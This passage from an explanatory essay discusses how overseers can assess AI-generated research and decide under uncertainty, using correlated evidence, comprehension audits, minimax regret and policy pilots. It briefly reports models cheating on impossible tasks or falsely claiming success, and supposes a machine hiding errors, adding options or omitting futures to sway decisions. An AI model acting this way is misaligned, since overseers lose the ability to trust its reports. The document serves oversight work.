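These are reasons to expect a problem, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss a machine's errors. They cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. They concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. In the study by Kirgis and others, the reviewers who rejected two machine-written papers found the faults easily. But automated research systems still have little outside checking. Among nine systems that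 ran the full cycle of research by themselves, Ding and colleagues found only one with external validation built into the cycle, and that system predated today's language models.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if reviewers caught every error in every study, they could still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the studies badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. If the papers are independent, the system is very probably safe, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave and that theory is false, they may all be wrong.

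Suppose a study favours a claim 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One favourable study triples the odds that the claim is true. Ten independent favourable studies multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, in which case each study has a 90% chance of a favourable result whether or not the claim is true. The ratio becomes

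(0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 5

The top line is the chance of ten favourable results if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the chance if it is false. The false assumption accounts for nearly all of the bottom line because 0.3¹⁰ is so small.

| Favourable studies | Support if independent | Support with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
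| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

Someone who started out undecided should give the claim a probability of 83% after ten favourable studies, not 99.998%. A thousand more studies of the same kind wouldn't raise the ratio above five to one, because the limit is one divided by the chance that the assumption the studies share is false. Panels of experts with correlated errors have a similar limit. If testing the assumption reduced the doubt about it from 20% to 5%, the same ten studies would support the claim by 20 to one. An overseer who has many machine-written studies should therefore usually examine what they have in common next.

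Dependence between studies can be hard to detect. It is easy to see when two papers use the same method, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that studies can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated. For example, two forecasts might err independently, each equally likely to err upwards or downwards, while a third errs upwards exactly when the first two err in the same direction. Any two of the forecasts are then independent, yet all three err upwards a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new AI system acquires an ability that many earlier studies had ruled out, all of those studies fail at once.

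Debate also stops helping here. Existing versions handle arguments whose conclusions follow from their parts. When each part is a probability, two systems could debate all ten studies and the judge could decide every dispute correctly, but somebody would still have to work out whether the combined odds are 59,000 to one or five to one.

### Remedies and their limits

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, which engineers use to argue that a plant or an aircraft is safe. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of the evidence, with arrows showing which items depend on which and probabilities attached to each. The calculation above is a very small network in which ten studies depend on a single assumption. A network shows the dependencies people know about, but it can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed.

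Overseers could also use less evidence, since a few studies have fewer hidden connections than a thousand. But if an agent chooses the key papers, the overseer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that agents periodically condense a body of research into a few new studies, which people could read in full. A separate agent reads only these new studies and tries to predict what the original research concluded. The closer its predictions, the higher the condensed version scores. However, the score measures only how well the condensed version reflects the original research, so if the original studies share a mistake, a good summary will contain it too.

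Developers can also improve review by selecting and training the reviewers, having agents point out the most important decisions in their work, or organising adversarial reviews. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for hard-to-supervise tasks. Splitting a task into smaller ones has a similar limit, because some of the smaller ones still need judgement. For example, someone has to decide how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, or how far a study of other states applies to the state in question. Splitting is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and how often that is true remains an open question.

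Researchers can at least measure how well these methods work on questions whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that only experts can judge, or having models continue research projects whose results came out after the models' training ended. They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. Such tests would show which errors get through, but applying the results to questions nobody can answer again requires assuming that those questions are like the ones tested.

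### Comprehension audits

Another approach is to test the people who approve the machine's work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for companies that develop AI. They analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then question the team responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The meeting might last 90 minutes. The team can use software to find and display its work but not to produce answers, and it gets too little notice to learn the material first. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain what the team did and why. If nobody can, the company must pause any release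 that depends on the work until someone does. Repeated failures have heavier consequences.

Auditors can't examine everything, but a random sample can reveal a widespread problem, as in the trials of 20 local programmes out of 100. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one piece in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

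A policy department could do something similar. An auditor who asked Deloitte's team what Adams had argued in the article they cited would probably have discovered within minutes that nobody had read it. The method would work less well on the ten studies, whose authors might explain every detail and still share a false assumption. Bodkin and colleagues also exempt AI developers from explaining why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the industry could. The audits are still a proposal, and no results yet show whether teams that pass them make fewer mistakes.

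## Choosing policies that depend less on whether the claim is right

After all these checks, the legislature may still not know whether a $17 minimum wage would eliminate 12,000 jobs, but it has to vote. Suppose most legislators would accept losing up to 15,000 jobs in return for higher pay for everyone else. The law would eliminate 12,000 jobs if the published study's result holds in their state, and about 5,300 if the effect is the weaker one considered earlier. They would vote for it in either case, so they only need to settle whether the losses could exceed 15,000.

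An overseer who can't confirm a claim can ask how much the decision depends on it. If it depends heavily on the claim, a different policy may depend on it less.

### How sure does the overseer need to be?

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, and their benefits, in millions of dollars, depend on whether a machine's claim is true.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100 | −80 |
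| Policy Y | 40 | 20 |

If the claim has probability p, the expected values are

X: 100p − 80(1 − p) = 180p − 80

Y: 40p + 20(1 − p) = 20p + 20

X is higher only if p is above 100/160, or 62.5%. Health economists call this kind of calculation threshold analysis.

The overseer only has to judge whether the claim's probability is above or below 62.5%. Ten studies that shared a doubtful assumption supported a claim at 83% instead of 99.998%, but X is the better choice at either probability. If X would lose 800 instead of 80 when the claim is false, the threshold would be about 93%, and X would be the better choice at 99.998% but not at 83%.

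### Minimax regret

Sometimes the overseer has no good reason to put the claim's probability above or below the threshold. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes two rules for people who don't find any probability credible. One of them, the maximin rule, picks the policy with the best worst case. Here that is Y, which yields at least 20, while X may lose 80.

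The minimax-regret rule compares each policy with the best one available in the same circumstances:

regret = value of the best policy − value of the chosen policy

If the claim is true, X is best, and choosing Y means a regret of 60. If it is false, Y is best, and choosing X means a regret of 100. The rule picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is again Y.

The two rules can disagree because minimax regret counts the gains that a cautious choice gives up. If X yielded 1,000 when the claim is true, maximin would still pick Y, but minimax regret would pick X because Y's largest regret would be 960.

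A government can also split its budget between some policies. If it puts a share z into X and the rest into Y, and the benefits are proportional to spending, its regret is 60(1 − z) if the claim is true and 100z if it is false. When z is 37.5%, the regret is only 37.5 in either case. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

### The case for expected value

People who prefer expected value object that minimax regret ignores how likely the claim is. If the claim is 99% likely, X has an expected value of 98 and Y of 40, but the rule still picks Y.

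They also doubt that anyone can avoid probabilities by declining to state them. In the two-policy example, minimax regret without splitting always gives the same choice as treating the claim as 50% likely. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has a similar result for a choice between an existing policy and a new one, where minimax regret gives the same choice as a planner who expects the midpoint of the possible range. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities. Manski answers that these "as if" probabilities need not correspond to anything in the world, so a planner can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

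A harder objection to answer is that adding a policy can change the rule's choice even if the rule rejects the new policy. Suppose someone adds policy Z, which yields 180 if the claim is true and loses 200 if it is false. X's largest regret is still 100, but Y's rises to 140 because Y now falls further behind the best policy when the claim is true. Z's largest regret is 220, so the rule rejects Z but switches from Y to X. A machine that drafts the list of options could therefore change the decision by adding such a policy, even though the expected values of X and Y would stay the same.

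Expected value seems the better guide when the overseer has evidence about the probability. If a track record supports a probability between 70% and 90% that the claim is right, X has the higher expected value throughout that range, and the overseer doesn't need minimax regret. If no one can defend a range narrower than 30% to 90%, the policy with the higher expected value depends on which probability the overseer picks. The overseer can at least calculate regret to see how much would be lost with each mistake.

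### Ranges under stated assumptions

To compare a forecast with their threshold, legislators need to know how far off the forecast might be, and analysts often don't tell them. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, criticizes exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can support. In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, said it would increase them by $562 billion. Neither gave a margin of error, although their estimates differed by $700 billion.

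Manski blames incentives rather than faulty logic. Each side may have reasoned correctly from its own assumptions, but politicians want a single number. In a story that he admits may be apocryphal, President Lyndon Johnson replied "Ranges are for cattle" when an economist gave him a forecast as a range.

Manski proposes that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publish a low and a high estimate for each bill, and use a fixed convention to pick any official number between them. British ministries already have to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of legislation. But in a primer on uncertainty that Manski commented on in draft, CBO (2025) still describes its estimates as single amounts, usually near the middle of the likely outcomes.

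A range also depends on assumptions, so Manski wants analysts to show what each one contributes. He and Daniel Nagin did this in 1998 when they studied whether confining young offenders in Utah to residential facilities makes them more likely to reoffend. With no assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. The data implied that confining everyone would increase crime if judges choose whichever sentence minimizes reoffending, but reduce it if they confine only the offenders they consider high-risk. A legislator who sees all three results knows to look next at how judges decide.

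The same approach can loosen the assumption that outcomes in two states would have moved in parallel without a new law. *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) instead assumes limits on how much outcomes could vary between places and over time. Suppose that after a minimum wage increase, a state gains 10,000 fewer jobs than a similar neighbour. If employment in the two states would otherwise have moved exactly in parallel, the law eliminated 10,000 jobs. If it could have diverged by up to 8,000 jobs anyway, the law eliminated between 2,000 and 18,000. If it could have diverged by up to 15,000, the law may have added as many as 5,000. No one can observe this divergence, but legislators can see that it would have to exceed 10,000 jobs for the law to have increased employment.

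### Robust decision making

Real plans depend on many uncertain assumptions at once. One method for such cases is robust decision making, which Lempert and Popper trace to work at the RAND Corporation in the early 1990s. It is meant for problems where people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. It has four steps.

1. The people who have to decide list their goals, their options and the main uncertainties.
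2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each option would do in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. The decision makers compare the options, revise them to deal with the failures, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used this approach. The agency had adopted a long-range plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's success in meeting its own targets. The agency considered the plan to have failed in any future where total costs were at least 20% above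 its original estimate.

The plan failed in about 120 futures. In most of them, precipitation fell by at least 10%, the share of it reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. Any one of these changes alone did little harm. RAND then tried versions of the plan in which managers would compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set limit.

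| Plan | Failures in 200 futures |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan | about 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly reviews | about 30 |
| Reviews, more recycling and more storage for dry years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these, and according to Lempert and colleagues, even people who doubted climate change supported it. But failing in 25 of 200 futures does not mean a 12.5% chance of failure, because nobody estimated how likely each future was. The improvement also comes from RAND's own model and assumes that future managers will act when the limit is passed.

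The method can also show that a dispute depends on a single assumption. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it eventually did. The budget office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that this one and the likelihood of an attack causing over $40 billion in losses mattered most. At almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee saved money. Members of Congress could see this without a precise forecast of terrorism, but they had to ask whether they would really refuse to help uninsured owners.

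Lempert and colleagues accept that ordinary forecasting works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Someone who can defend probabilities for the 200 futures can still calculate expected values.

### Buying a partial test

The water agency's five-yearly reviews were useful because they would let managers learn something before spending all the money. A government can learn more by first introducing a policy in a few randomly chosen districts. The other districts then show roughly what would have happened without it, so part of the claim can be tested.

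Waiting for an early indicator can also help. Suppose the claim behind policies X and Y has a 50% chance of being true, and a sign has an 80% chance of appearing within six months if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If the sign appears, the probability that the claim is true rises to 73%, which is above the threshold, and the government should choose X. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 22%, and Y is better. Choosing immediately means choosing Y, with an expected value of $30 million. Waiting to see whether the sign appears raises the expected value to $39 million, so the wait is worth up to $9 million. If the delay would cost more than that, the government should act now.

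The overseer should ask how likely an early sign would be if the claim were false, because a machine could propose signs that would appear whether or not the claim is true. Even a good early sign may not predict the final result. For example, a training course may lead people to apply for more jobs but not to get them.

### A pilot in Bangladesh

Many poor families in northern Bangladesh run short of food in the months before harvest, while cities offer temporary work. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* describes a 2008 randomised trial with 1,900 households in 100 villages, which offered some households a payment if a family member migrated for work. Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak reported in 2014 that an offer worth $8.50 led an additional 22% of households to send a migrant, and that those families ate better.

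The charity Evidence Action then expanded the programme in stages. In 2017 it reached almost 700 villages, and researchers ran another randomised trial before any further expansion. GiveWell reports that the offers did not significantly increase migration this time, and the International Growth Centre (IGC) says that income and consumption didn't rise either. A government that had gone straight from the first trial to a national programme would have spent far more, and without a comparison group it might never have noticed the failure. Evidence Action also learned in 2019 of allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials, and it closed the programme that year.

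The researchers couldn't be sure why the effect disappeared. IGC's *Lessons learned from a scale-up of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* suggests that a larger programme needs different management, which can weaken its effect even if the service hardly changes. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a Kenyan school reform that teachers' unions resisted when the government took it over.

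A programme's effects can also change when it is large enough to alter the market around it. Suppose a town has 200 vacancies and a pilot trains 100 people, who all find work. If the course only moved them ahead of other applicants, the pilot looks like a success even though total employment hasn't changed. Training 1,000 people would then be mostly wasted.

A small pilot can also make a policy look worse than it is. J-PAL's *Migration Subsidies and Rural Labor Markets in Bangladesh* describes a trial that varied what share of each village's households received travel grants. Households without grants benefited too, and farm wages rose. A pilot with only a few grants per village would probably have missed these effects.

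Governments can design pilots to catch such effects by varying how many people take part and having the people who would administer the full policy run them. Failures are useful too. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* explains how teaching programmes that had failed in ordinary schools helped Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues develop two versions that worked in government schools. But applying a pilot's result to a national policy still requires the likeness premise. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) points out that the usual methods for choosing policies by minimax regret also assume that the data are like the population the policy will affect.

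### What caution can't cover

Some choices can't be tried on a small scale first. A country can't sign a trade treaty for a tenth of its economy, and a drug company that has sold its generics business may be unable to buy it back if gene therapy disappoints. During a bank run or an epidemic, waiting for a pilot may do more harm than choosing the wrong policy. In such cases the threshold still shows how confident the overseer should be before acting, but the overseer may have no way to become that confident.

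The numbers in the table are also claims. If Y would lose 60 rather than gain 20 when the machine's claim is false, the threshold for choosing X falls from 62.5% to 25%. The overseer therefore has to check the cautious policy as well as the bold one. Y is easier to check if it is a familiar policy with a track record.

Someone also has to list the possible futures. Manski notes that decision theory assumes this list is complete and offers no way to handle possibilities nobody has thought of. The water agency's 2005 plan looked sound partly because it left out climate change. If the machine under review writes the list, it may omit, through ignorance or on purpose, the futures in which its own plan fails, and the plan will then pass every test. As with the search for rival theories, the overseer should also give this job to specialists and other developers' models, though they may miss the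 same futures.
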